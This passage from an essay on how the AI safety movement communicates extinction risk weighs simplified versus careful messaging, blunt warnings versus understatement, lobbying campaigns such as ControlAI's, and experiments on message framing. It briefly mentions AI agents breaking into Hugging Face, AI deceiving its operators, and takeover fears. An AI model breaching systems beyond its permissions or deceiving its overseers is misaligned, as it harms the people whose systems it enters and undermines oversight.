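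Vaughan's main example is "earning to give", the idea that some people can do the most good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. The full argument depends partly on whether somebody else would have done the job anyway. One of its promoters had published a 15-page philosophy paper on it, and another had written a 100-page master's thesis. When they gave the press a simpler version, one of the resulting headlines was six words long, close to Arnold's limit: "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

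Distortion of this kind might do lasting harm as well as annoy people. Vaughan borrows a model from Owen Cotton-Barratt, who separates how much people know about an idea from how warmly they feel towards it. In this model, making an idea better known without making it better liked may bring in some supporters quickly but put off people whom a better explanation would have won over later.

The headlines are good evidence of distortion but poor evidence of lasting damage, because Vaughan doesn't count the people they put off or those who first heard of effective altruism through them and later joined. People who attend a conference for several days are also keen before they arrive, so the conference may not be the reason they understand the ideas better. *Why we're getting the fidelity model wrong*, a reply by an activist with more than six years of social media campaigning, broadly supports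 the model but argues that effective altruists misapply it.

The lesson from earning to give applies less to AI safety, because most Americans already wanted AI slowed down before they had heard much from the movement. A garbled message is less likely to turn them against caution than a garbled headline was to turn readers against effective altruists on Wall Street. The risk is greater for MIRI's demand for a worldwide halt, which few people support and which depends on more of the movement's argument.

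Vaughan's example also supports simplifying more than he acknowledges. Careful explanations of earning to give already existed, at 15 pages and at 100, but they didn't protect anyone from the headlines because hardly any of the public were going to read them. If an idea attracts attention and the people who understand it best don't write a short version, a journalist or an opponent will.

Jargon can misinform people. AI researchers call the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far more capable a "takeoff", and many of those who expect a "slow takeoff" think it could be over within a few years. A newcomer who hears "slow" and pictures several decades would mistake the warning for reassurance. A longer explanation would help here, but only if it used plain words.

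Hedges can mislead in the same direction. Coxon complained that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. Listeners will take measured phrasing as a sign that the speaker isn't very worried, which is false if Coxon is right. But his complaint is about vague hedges. A hedge can also be a number, and Hubinger's number didn't reassure the presenter of *Newsnight*. These are anecdotes from one heated month, and experiments on stating uncertainty are a better guide to what listeners hear.

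A short statement doesn't have to be false, either. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 contained no probability or date, so neither could be lost, and a voter who agreed with it would probably support the same laws after reading a whole book. Campaigners can write sentences like that, but readers won't find the reasons for the claim in them, as Coxon's critics demonstrated. Marcus had to guess at Coxon's argument because, as far as he knew, Coxon hadn't spelled one out, so he answered Yudkowsky and Soares's book instead. Ioan Marc Jones, a freelance writer for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, went further in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026), asking what evidence Coxon had offered and answering "None".

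### Does argument favour the truth?

If the movement finds a short, accurate and memorable message, its opponents can find one too. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander raised this difficulty in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). He calls a method of persuasion symmetric if it works as well for people who are wrong as for people who are right. Violence is the obvious example, because a villain can punch as hard as a hero. Documentaries are another. A health agency can film a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man whose cancer came from asbestos and whose life was saved by tobacco-funded research. Rhetoric is also symmetric, since both Martin Luther King and Hitler moved crowds with it.

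Symmetric methods work equally well whether a side is right or wrong, so a side that relies only on them should expect to win about half the time. When it wins, Alexander says, it wins "by coincidence". Reasoned argument is asymmetric because the side that is right can usually find better evidence and more experts to support it. Over many disputes, a small advantage of this kind would eventually matter more than a brilliant film.

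Both sides in the politics of AI can use simple messages. Opponents can answer an advertisement about runaway AI with one about Chinese AI, and polls suggest that most Americans are receptive to both. Once both advertisements have run, the side with more money may win.

The kind of argument Alexander has in mind requires two people who disagree to both want the conversation, respect each other, stick to an agreed subject, and have no audience cheering them on. He admits that this is slow, doesn't scale, and works only on people who are nearly ready to change their minds, but he hopes those people will turn out to be unusually influential. Representative Casar, who was persuaded by a whole book, is the sort of convert he would want.

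Alexander's evidence shows that facts can influence people, but not that truth has an advantage. The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler had found that correcting a false belief could make people cling to it harder. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tried to reproduce this and found the opposite. The four then designed a larger study together, in which most corrections did not backfire. Alexander also quotes Trump supporters who told him that his essay against Trump had shaken them but had not changed their vote. Neither the joint study nor the comments compare a sound argument with a well-made bad one. His claim that truth has an advantage therefore rests on reasoning, and he has since raised the possibility that on some questions debate leads people to worse conclusions than tradition would.

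A movement that might be mistaken also loses its best chance of discovering its errors when it gives up good-faith argument, however well its public campaigns do. AI safety researchers learn something about whether they are right if they keep winning disputes with sceptical computer scientists, whereas winning a referendum with a frightening advertisement shows them only that the advertisement was effective.

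Those who favour a simpler message usually reply that opponents won't wait for slow argument to work. Coxon found this out within days. Marcus reports that people who were apparently on the political right lied about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and portrayed him, without real evidence, as a Democratic operative. Someone else called him an entry-level employee, although he had already spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. A long paper on machine learning would not have protected him from these attacks. Epistemic standards are worth little unless an opponent shares them. Marcus does, and it helped that he corrected the record before disagreeing with Coxon, whose forecast he thinks is absurd.

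Alexander accepts most of the reply. He tells his readers to use symmetric weapons such as rhetoric, if only because the other side will, so nobody can fairly cite him against using them. He objects to treating rhetoric as a long-term solution. But his own method relies on small gains over many rounds, and if Coxon is right, the world may have only about four years. If Coxon is wrong about the timing, the movement can be patient and has more to lose by relying on rhetoric. People's views on how to persuade the public therefore depend partly on their forecasts, which may be why the two sides struggle to persuade each other.

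### What campaigning does to the campaigners

Long before he had a political campaign of his own, Yudkowsky worried about what political argument does to the people making it. "Arguments are soldiers," he wrote in *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007). Once people know which side they are on, they feel they must support every argument for it, and pointing out a weak one feels like stabbing an ally in the back. He attributes this to evolution, arguing that losing a political argument could get our distant ancestors killed, but he offers no experimental evidence for this.

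This might happen in AI safety if a member notices that a leaflet quotes the share of researchers who see some chance of catastrophe but leaves out how widely their estimates differ. She would point this out at once in a seminar, but in the week before a vote she has to weigh the correction against the bill's chances of passing. If she stays quiet often enough, she may stop checking the leaflets.

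Some evidence suggests this hasn't happened yet. MIRI printed Thiergart's dissent in its own strategy update, and LessWrong users corrected the sympathiser who spoke of "nuking" data centres. But both cases come from early in the public campaign and from a community that prides itself on correcting people. Yudkowsky wrote that he was not asking anyone to be apolitical. He advised people to learn to reason on less heated subjects, such as Louis XVI, and to avoid gratuitous digs at the other party.

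Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, worries about a different habit. In *“PR” is corrosive; “reputation” is not* (2021), she contrasts two ways of caring about what other people think. Someone who protects a reputation, which Salamon also calls honour, has fixed standards and wants to be known for keeping them. Someone who manages PR tries to predict which words will upset people and avoids those words. Without a fixed standard, they have to rely on these guesses, and they may become so afraid of imagined reactions that they stop communicating much at all.

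Salamon offers no data either. One reviewer agreed that upholding a standard is a bounded task and that avoiding all offence is an endless one. He was less sure that trying to avoid all offence makes people fear imaginary threats, and would suggest they check whether this is true of them. Another found the idea helpful but wanted to know when Salamon had used it. Ignoring PR entirely also has a drawback, because it leaves a group's enemies to describe it.

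Still, Salamon's argument is hard to use in defence of long, hedged prose. The executives whom Coxon accuses of trying to sound sensible are managing PR by Salamon's definition, and so is the advocate who talks about bioweapons instead of extinction because extinction sounds odd. A blunt sentence that the speaker believes and would defend to anyone meets her standard. Her warning applies to slogans only if someone chose the words because they tested well.

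A third concern is that recruits may learn the movement's conclusions without its arguments. People who organise introductory courses on AI safety have noticed participants skimming the readings, deferring to whoever leads the discussion, and going home convinced of something they couldn't defend. Researchers who start from a bad argument may spend years on a useless solution. But these courses consist of long texts and face-to-face discussion in small groups, which is close to Vaughan's ideal, so length and depth don't guarantee understanding. Organisers have suggested asking participants to summarise the argument in their own words and then make the best case against it, which would test understanding whatever the length of the reading.

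How much this matters depends on what the recruits will do. An engineer trying to prevent an AI from deceiving its operators needs to know why it might, but someone who calls her senator may not, just as most people who accept a vaccine couldn't explain how it works. The main danger is that the callers come to outnumber the engineers and start setting the agenda, which is a problem of how a mass movement governs itself.

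### What happens when the dates pass?

Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings both have deadlines. If humanity is still here in January 2031, or in September 2036, many people will conclude that they were wrong. But if a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of ten disasters a 10% chance, we should expect nine of them not to happen. When the message leaves out the probability, a listener who remembers only that AI was going to kill everyone by 2030 will count humanity's survival as a false alarm, however well calibrated the forecaster was.

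Critics have begun to compare AI warnings with earlier predictions of catastrophe that did not come true. *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), an essay in the magazine Palladium, places AI at the end of a long line of technological doomsdays, after nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming, and observes that civilisation is still standing. The essay concedes that each prediction should be judged on its merits. Survival is also weaker evidence against such warnings than it looks, because people can see many extinction warnings fail but nobody would survive to see one proved right.

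Palladium's own historical account contradicts the cruder claim that people greet every new technology as the end of the world. It found no popular fear of technological apocalypse during the Industrial Revolution. The closest thing was the 19th-century "coal question", a worry among intellectuals that industry would end when the coal ran out.

Other critics mix up several kinds of failed prediction. *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom*, published in The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to both climate and AI regulation, lists forecasts whose dates have passed, such as ice-free Arctic summers. But its AI example is a Senate committee report warning that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade, and most of that decade is still to come. Ioan Marc Jones cites Bill Gates's 2004 promise to eradicate spam within two years and Elon Musk's promise to put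 a man on Mars within ten, which were sales talk and didn't come from safety researchers. He also claims that fears of losing control have not come to pass, although OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face three months earlier. The confusion matters because Pull the Plug campaigns against the everyday harms of AI and ought to be a natural ally. If its writers, such as Jones, can't tell a safety warning from an advertisement, less interested readers probably won't either.

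Marcus makes a more careful version of the complaint in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across the whole range of mental tasks, is further off than the companies claim. He fears that early alarms will create a "boy-who-cried wolf situation" when true AGI arrives, with people ignoring warnings about a danger that may by then be real.

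So far there is little sign that the movement has lost credibility through failed predictions. The open letter and the one-sentence statement of 2023 named no year for a catastrophe, and Americans have grown more worried since then. Some people in the movement had feared that by 2028 the alarm of 2023 would look silly, just as the danger was becoming acute. Others replied that AI would keep producing impressive and unsettling things in the meantime, and as of 2026 they have been right. Sympathisers who searched for specific failed forecasts of AI catastrophe found almost none, although a search by sympathisers is weak evidence.

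Kokotajlo's case is the nearest thing to a real test. He helped write the scenario *AI 2027* and has since reconsidered its timing. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* covered the change and still treated him as credible, partly because in 2021 he had correctly anticipated the boom in chatbots. He also testified at the Senate hearing on rogue AI. Apparently a forecaster can change a date without losing his audience if he does it openly and has been right before. But few campaigners have a record like his, and nobody knows how the public will react when the date predicted for extinction passes and nothing happens.

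Success could also look like a false alarm. Programmers spent years repairing computers that would have misread the year 2000, and many people remember it as a panic over nothing. If governments slow AI down and no disaster follows, Coxon's critics will be able to cite 2030 as another false alarm.

Campaigners can avoid failed predictions by refusing to give dates, as Yudkowsky generally has. His critics then say that nothing could prove him wrong, and a busy legislator has little reason to act this year on a danger that might arrive at any time. Campaigners could instead give a date and a probability, and name the developments that would change their estimate before that date. Hubinger gave a date and a probability in about fifty words, and one more sentence would have been enough to name those developments.

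## Does blunt talk of extinction work better than understatement?

Hubinger said plainly what he believed and reached a huge audience. Some advocates have argued for years that everyone who fears extinction should speak this plainly. They think the movement has lost audiences by hiding its main fear behind smaller, more respectable ones, and that naming the fear would make its speakers both more honest and more persuasive. They can point to some real successes, though it is hard to tell how much bluntness contributed.

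### The case for saying it plainly

By 2024 several people had advised MIRI's communications staff to be more diplomatic. MIRI declined, explaining that many other groups were already bargaining and building coalitions. Employees of those groups often agreed with MIRI in private but gave a watered-down version in public, so a candid group was still needed. MIRI also thought that audiences no longer responded to political performance and could tell when someone was manipulating them. Most importantly, it believed that only "the full unvarnished message" would move anyone to take measures as drastic as the ones it wanted. It expected to lose some invitations but keep its reputation for straight talk.

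These reasons don't all apply to everyone. A vacant role is a reason for one organisation to fill it, but that reason weakens as others join. The need for a blunt message follows from wanting a worldwide halt, whereas a group that wants companies to report accidents can succeed without convincing legislators that their children will die. The claim about audiences applies more generally, but MIRI offered no evidence for it.

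Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and Gabriel Alfour had made a moral argument the year before in their essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They kept meeting people who wanted AI development to stop but publicly asked for something milder because they thought a stop was infeasible. Leahy and Alfour held that hiding a belief in a way that predictably leaves others with a false one is lying, even if every sentence is true. By that standard, a campaigner who mainly fears an AI takeover but warns officials about bioweapons is lying.

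Nate Soares (2025) argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that speakers who seem ashamed of their beliefs are unpersuasive, because listeners pick up on social cues and learn to treat those beliefs as shameful. He wants people to be frank about the danger, but they can still be polite. For example, someone can tell a senator that he need not agree, say what the danger is, and offer to work with him on other things in the meantime.

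In his best story, he urged the other guests at a dinner with an elected official to speak their minds. Their boldest suggestion was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity and that this could start in as little as three years.

Soares also cites the responses to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he and Yudkowsky showed to prominent people before it came out. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. People they had a faint personal connection to, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, mostly responded well too. Cold emails to celebrities got few replies, and most people who work in AI declined to comment.

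Soares acknowledges these gaps, and the results are still better than one might expect for a book with that title. They show that intelligent outsiders will take the blunt argument seriously once they have read all of it, but not how the title alone affects people who never open the book. Public support from elected officials would matter most, but they mostly declined to comment, and when Soares wrote, none of the members of Congress who had praised the book privately had agreed to endorse it.

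Alfour thinks officials are silent because most of them have never heard the argument, rather than because they consider it disreputable. He divides lobbying into getting attention, giving information, persuading and prompting action, and calls persuasion "literally the easiest step" because people already care about staying alive.

Soares's dinner guest had heard the argument, but a think tank head who regularly meets officials agrees that most have not. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* says that a large majority of the people who organise AI summits or work at the UN, the OECD and the European Commission have never had the conversation, though some have had it and dismissed the idea. The post also describes how advocates prevent that conversation. About ten civil society organisations, most of which had signed a public call for limits on AI, drafted a joint submission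 to an international consultation. Hoping to gain access, they left every specific risk out of the final text. The think tank declined to sign, but it had earlier removed the page about risks from its own website, which its head now regrets.

The think tank head disagrees with Alfour about how easy persuasion is, arguing that a half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff will change almost nothing and that officials need to hear the message several times from independent people. Both may be right if Alfour measures success by signatures and the think tank head measures it by changed priorities.

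### What the book achieved

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached the New York Times bestseller list, but this is weaker evidence of public interest than it looks, because Soares had asked sympathisers to order copies in advance so that the book would enter the charts. The book still reached well beyond those sympathisers. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) name Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, who are far apart politically, among the people who praised it.

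Reviewers disagreed more about the book's argument than about its tone. Yomoyomo's sceptical Japanese review, *触媒としての人工知能* (2026), describes the harshest one, by the science writer Adam Becker in the Atlantic. Becker found the concept of superintelligence vague and thought the authors had projected a billionaire's appetite for power onto machines. Yomoyomo had recoiled from Yudkowsky's TIME article in 2023 and disagrees with the book, but accepts that its reasoning describes one possibility and credits the authors with working hard to reach general readers. In Spain, El Español's *Si alguien la crea, todos moriremos* (2026) judged that the book was not sensationalist and gave adequate reasons for its claims, and saw its alarming title as a prompt for debate.

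The book's clearest political success has been in Congress. Representative Brad Sherman held it up in the chamber in January 2026, and it persuaded Representative Casar. Senator Sanders heard the same message when he visited the authors. According to yomoyomo, Yudkowsky told Sanders that a sufficiently powerful AI would discard people. When Sanders asked what that meant, Yudkowsky told him to assume that everyone dies.

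In September, Sanders and Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had staff and safety rules in place. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The House and Senate versions went to committee, and neither has become law.

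It is remarkable that members of Congress proposed anything so close to MIRI's programme. But Sanders was already uneasy about AI when he went to see the book's authors, and he introduced the bill about two weeks after Coxon's resignation. The book probably shaped what the two men proposed, but it is less clear how much it influenced their decision to act that month.

### ControlAI in Westminster

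The best evidence that plain talk works on politicians comes from ControlAI. It began writing to British lawmakers in December 2024, with about three people and no contacts in Parliament. By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed a statement on superintelligence (lgonza, 2026, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*). Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. Among lawmakers who had not supported the campaign before a meeting, 48.5% signed after one. ControlAI (2026) says it had briefed 279 lawmakers by March, including some in Canada and Germany, where it had one employee each.

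Members of a group that works with ControlAI wrote the assessment, and they disclose the connection. They compared ControlAI's campaign with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest in recent history. That ranking depends on which politicians are counted. ControlAI looks about twice as fast as Zero Hour, a climate campaign, when the total includes peers and members of devolved legislatures. Among MPs alone, who hold most of the power, the two recruited at the same rate.

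| Campaign | MPs who signed | Time taken | MPs per year | What they supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 months | about 35 | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI |
| Zero Hour | 192 | about 5½ years | about 35 | A climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge | 87 | about a year | about 87 | A referendum on EU membership |
| The Big Ask | 412 | 3½ years | about 118 | A parliamentary motion for a climate law |

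The other campaigns, though, took up issues that politicians had been discussing for years. When ControlAI began, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement about extinction from AI.

The statement that lawmakers signed is milder than ControlAI's briefings to them. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, but on the signatories' own behalf it says only that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". It asks the government to deliver the binding regulation it had promised and doesn't mention a ban. An MP who thought extinction far-fetched could honestly sign it. Alfour says the evidence he shows lawmakers most often is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, which is also restrained. ControlAI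 combines blunt briefings with cautious texts, so its results are partly evidence that cautious texts work.

One sceptic on LessWrong looked up five of the MPs who signed the statement and found that only one, Ben Lake, had given a speech on superintelligence. For the others, he found either nothing on AI or remarks about deepfakes and data centres. Five is a small sample, and some peers have gone much further. Lord Hunt called for an international moratorium in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, and Browne (2026), a former defence secretary who also signed, argued that a prohibition is in every state's interest.

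By September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, for an outright ban on building superintelligence in Britain. They wrote in support of a bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced three days earlier, Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. ControlAI had drafted the bill. The government said it was the wrong approach, and bills of this type very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Still, Alfour has said he wants lawmakers to take a series of public steps, each harder than the last, and the move from the mild statement to a ban fits that plan.

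Nobody knows how many lawmakers would have signed after a cautious message, because ControlAI gave all of them the blunt one. The politicians who agreed to a meeting were probably more open to the subject than those who ignored the email. They also got a personal briefing and a specific request, which would help almost any cause. The assessment attributes another five to ten signatures to the more than 10,000 emails that constituents sent. ControlAI also had an insider by July, when Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, was leading its campaign, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*.

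Events also helped. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's head, Andrea Miotti, credits Coxon's resignation with waking lawmakers "the world over". Coxon was very blunt, so his effect counts in favour of plain speech. But having just resigned from Anthropic gave him an authority that a lobbyist can't gain by copying his words. Coxon had less influence on Sobel's bill, because ControlAI must have been drafting it before his resignation made news.

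Burnham himself shifted after hearing much more cautious advice. He told a parliamentary committee that AI was at a "tipping point" and that controlling it would be the main aim of Britain's presidency of the G20. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he cited the government's AI Security Institute, which believed, but was not certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He repeated the institute's hedge and still sounded alarmed. Ministers seldom meet campaigners like ControlAI, which had about one recorded ministerial meeting on AI between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with at least 530 for the industry. Careful official advice may influence ministers more than blunt warnings from campaigners they rarely meet.

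### One veto, two explanations

Soares's dispute with the drafters of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, shows how hard it is to learn from a single political defeat. While friends of his were drafting it, he advised them to say much more explicitly that AI could cause human extinction, and to demand regulation strong enough to prevent that. They wrote a narrower bill. By his account, it started with only "the faintest of teeth" and lost them in the legislature, leaving something close to a requirement that AI companies file annual safety reports. Legislators passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

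One of the drafters concluded that Soares's advice had been dead wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and a weaker version might have survived. Soares concluded that the bill had been too timid. He pointed to Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put the United States behind China, and to J. D. Vance, who said it would protect established companies from new competitors. Both men were talking about AI as an ordinary industry. Soares asked why the bill's supporters were requesting annual reports if they really believed that everyone might die. He thinks politicians notice that kind of mismatch and suspect a hidden motive.

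Soares admits that politicians could have rejected the bill either because they found it too alarming or because they missed the danger it addressed. His quotations from Cruz and Vance don't help much to settle which, because neither had a vote in California. Newsom's official objection was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security, which doesn't clearly favour either explanation.

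Later events give the drafter some support. In 2025 Scott Wiener, the state senator who had sponsored SB 1047, tried again with a narrower bill, which became California's law on safety plans and incident reports. Soares could reply that a published plan won't stop a superintelligence, and that a law too weak to avert the danger is no victory. The two friends disagree about what a bill is for, so whether a bill passes can't show which of them is right.

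The drafter said the book's endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of which ideas politicians would accept. But the drafter still isn't sure that SB 1047 should have been bolder, because a message that works in 2025 might have failed two years earlier. That seems right, since AI improved a great deal in those two years and many more people started using it.

### When honest speakers disagree

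If everyone in the AI safety movement says candidly what they believe, the movement won't have one message, because its members believe different things. For example, one researcher might tell a committee that there is a 95% chance that AI will kill everyone, while another tells the same committee that the chance is 10%.

The more worried witness says, "If companies carry on like this, I expect all of us to die." The less worried one says, "I expect us to survive, but I think there is a one-in-ten chance that we won't, and nobody should be allowed to take that chance with other people's lives." Neither has softened or exaggerated their view. If they swapped statements, both would be lying, the first to sound reasonable and the second to get attention.

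They would also ask for different laws. If both believed that a safety programme would halve the risk, the less worried witness would still see a 5% chance of extinction, and she might accept the programme as a first step. Her colleague would see a 47.5% chance, so he would keep asking for a halt. A legislator who averaged their original estimates would get 52.5%, which both witnesses think is badly wrong.

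Even the 10% can stand for two quite different beliefs. Leaving aside disasters caused by weaker systems, the chance of extinction is the chance that someone builds a superintelligence multiplied by the chance that it kills everyone once built:

P(extinction) = P(built) × P(everyone dies, if built)

Two researchers can both put the chance that superhuman AI kills everyone at 10% for different reasons. One is certain that companies will build it and thinks it would then have a 10% chance of killing everyone. The other thinks it would certainly kill everyone, but that governments have a 90% chance of preventing it from being built. Only the second could honestly repeat the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares has the second researcher's position in mind when he says that people who expect humanity to change course should still make clear that it is now heading for disaster.

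When honest people with different estimates of the risk sign a joint statement, they can say only what the least worried of them believes. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk although they considered it a severe understatement, according to Business Standard's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Understatement can therefore come from honest compromise as well as from cowardice, and Leahy and Alfour's essay gives too little weight to that possibility.

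Hubinger's case shows that speakers can be heard without quoting a higher estimate than their own. He put the risk at a little above 10%. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports that after his and Coxon's warnings, the former cabinet minister Darren Jones called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Jones wanted safe development under regulation and specifically ruled out a ban on innovation, which is roughly how one would expect a listener to respond to a 10% risk.

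### Does certainty cost credibility?

People who really are close to certain of extinction face a harder problem. *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, a post by a former English teacher who works at MIRI, sets out the organisation's rules, which include labelling conjectures and avoiding weak arguments. A sympathetic commenter replied that the movement loses a lot of credibility when it overstates how sure anyone can be, and that saying "if we build it we all die" invites critics to mock the people who say it as fools or frauds. The commenter would prefer to say that nobody knows how hard it is to control a superintelligence, and that companies shouldn't build one until they know.

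One answer comes from MIRI's rules, under which staff are supposed to sound "exactly as alarmed as the situation warrants (and no more)". If they are nearly certain, they would be pretending if they expressed doubt in public. Soares makes the same point about a speaker who gives a hesitant answer for fear of looking overconfident to colleagues with lower estimates. An employee who replied to the commenter added that MIRI speaks only for itself and has never claimed to represent a scientific consensus.

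This would be a good answer to someone who wanted MIRI to feign doubt, but the commenter asked MIRI to mention how widely experts disagree. MIRI knows that they do and could candidly say so. A witness can tell a committee that she expects extinction, that many of her colleagues think it unlikely, and why she thinks they are mistaken. Her testimony would be somewhat less forceful. But if she leaves out the disagreement and a legislator learns of it from an industry lobbyist an hour later, the legislator may wonder what else she left out.

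How a speaker phrases a blunt claim also matters. Another participant in the discussion of Soares's essay warned against treating a contested belief as obvious, because listeners may feel that the speaker thinks they are idiots. A third noticed that Soares's examples of courageous speech all used "I", as in "I don't think humanity should be doing it", which leaves the listener free to disagree. His examples of cowardly speech tended to presume agreement, as in "we can all agree".

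Reactions to the book's title suggest that certainty attracts some readers and annoys others. Williams (2026), in *Book review*, called it "hyperbolic" and hadn't planned to read the book. A Swiss writer, in Watson's *Wenn jemand sie baut, sterben alle*, described a thesis with no shades of grey and thought it sounded extreme enough to be worth thinking through. Both wrote about the book, but a reader whom the title put off for good would not have published a review.

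### Sincere warnings can still be wrong

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal technology", accept that most people who warn of extinction are sincere, but they think the warnings are mistaken and bad for safety. In their view, AI will matter about as much as the industrial revolution did, and it mostly amplifies dangers that society already neglects, such as pandemics and cyberattacks that cascade across the internet. They want governments to spend far more on resilience against these dangers. They argue that a frightening prediction about superintelligence gets attention that better-supported warnings deserve.

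Speaking candidly doesn't resolve this objection. But a movement that states its fears openly gives critics like Narayanan and Kapoor a specific claim to refute, while a submission that names no risk does not.

Whether talk of extinction crowds out other AI harms is partly a factual question. Some critics say that politicians remember only a few points from any meeting, so extinction will displace issues such as biased software that decides who gets a mortgage. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that people on both sides assert their view without evidence. The little evidence available from official forums suggests that extinction isn't crowding out much there, because hardly anyone mentions it. *The current bottleneck is political will* looked at 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI and found that almost none discussed existential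 risk, while the most recent G7 meeting gave priority to child safety.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a better case about the news media, which covered Coxon's prediction far more than the breach at Hugging Face. But the prediction may not have drawn coverage away from the breach, since reporters had largely dropped that story before Coxon resigned.

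## Which messages change minds in experiments?

Researchers can test whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries by showing it to randomly chosen people and not to others. The same method can test almost any claim about wording. But only some studies of AI messages use it, and even those mostly measured what people said a few minutes after reading.

### Warnings of extinction and worries about the present

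*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and some British. Some participants read five headlines, each with its opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

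The existential headlines made people take existential risk slightly more seriously. People rated how capable AI is of causing such a catastrophe on a five-point scale, and the headlines raised the average rating by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. That is about as much as if one reader in four had moved up one point.

Reading about extinction mostly left people's worry about present harms unchanged. In the first study, their worry rose slightly, by 0.18 points. In the second, those who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which critics could cite as evidence of a distraction. But that result narrowly missed the stricter threshold researchers use when they test many hypotheses at once, since some will look true by luck. In the third and largest study, the difference was small and in the opposite direction.

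These experiments were large, and Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, so it is reasonable to conclude that one person can worry about both present and existential harms. Participants also thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they read. But the critics' complaint is partly about limited resources, such as newspaper space, research money and ministers' time. Five headlines in an online survey can't show how editors and ministers divide those. The researchers also measured whether participants would sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article gives results only for beliefs.

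### What people say would move them

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that extinction makes a poor opening theme. Two of the four researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. The themes were jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions. In each one, they saw four randomly picked messages and chose the most and the least compelling as a reason to do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative.

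Messages about jobs ranked first among the six topics. Messages about children also did well, and their results varied least, so which one people saw mattered less. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most groups, although it ranked fourth among 18-to-24-year-olds.

Forcing people to choose between messages has an advantage over asking them to rate each one, because many people rate everything highly. But it only ranks the themes and doesn't show whether all 18 messages, or none, would have led people to make a call. Trippenbach and colleagues also didn't measure opinions before and after reading. Participants predicted their own behaviour, which people do badly.

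The team's own focus groups give a reason to doubt those predictions. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw their own job as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. According to an informal online summary of another survey on AI messages, people mention unemployment unprompted before any other harm, but the subject does little to make them act. The summary also reports that reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. If that holds up, extinction messages may fall short because they state the outcome without showing how it could happen.

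Three sentences are also a small sample of what one could say on a theme. One message about mental health, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it lowered the average for its whole theme. Without it, people picked the mental health messages as best about as often as worst. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the theme matters more than the way a message handles it. Their results support this for jobs and children, but for existential risk they show only how the three tested sentences performed.

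Much of their paper is argument rather than data. To explain why messages about extinction fail, they propose that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers they have never experienced. They took these ideas from research on other subjects and acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for them in the case of AI. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, fits this explanation poorly, since they cite it as having moved the public. They reply that many viewers remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. That is plausible, but it means people can engage with the prospect of mass death when they can picture it.

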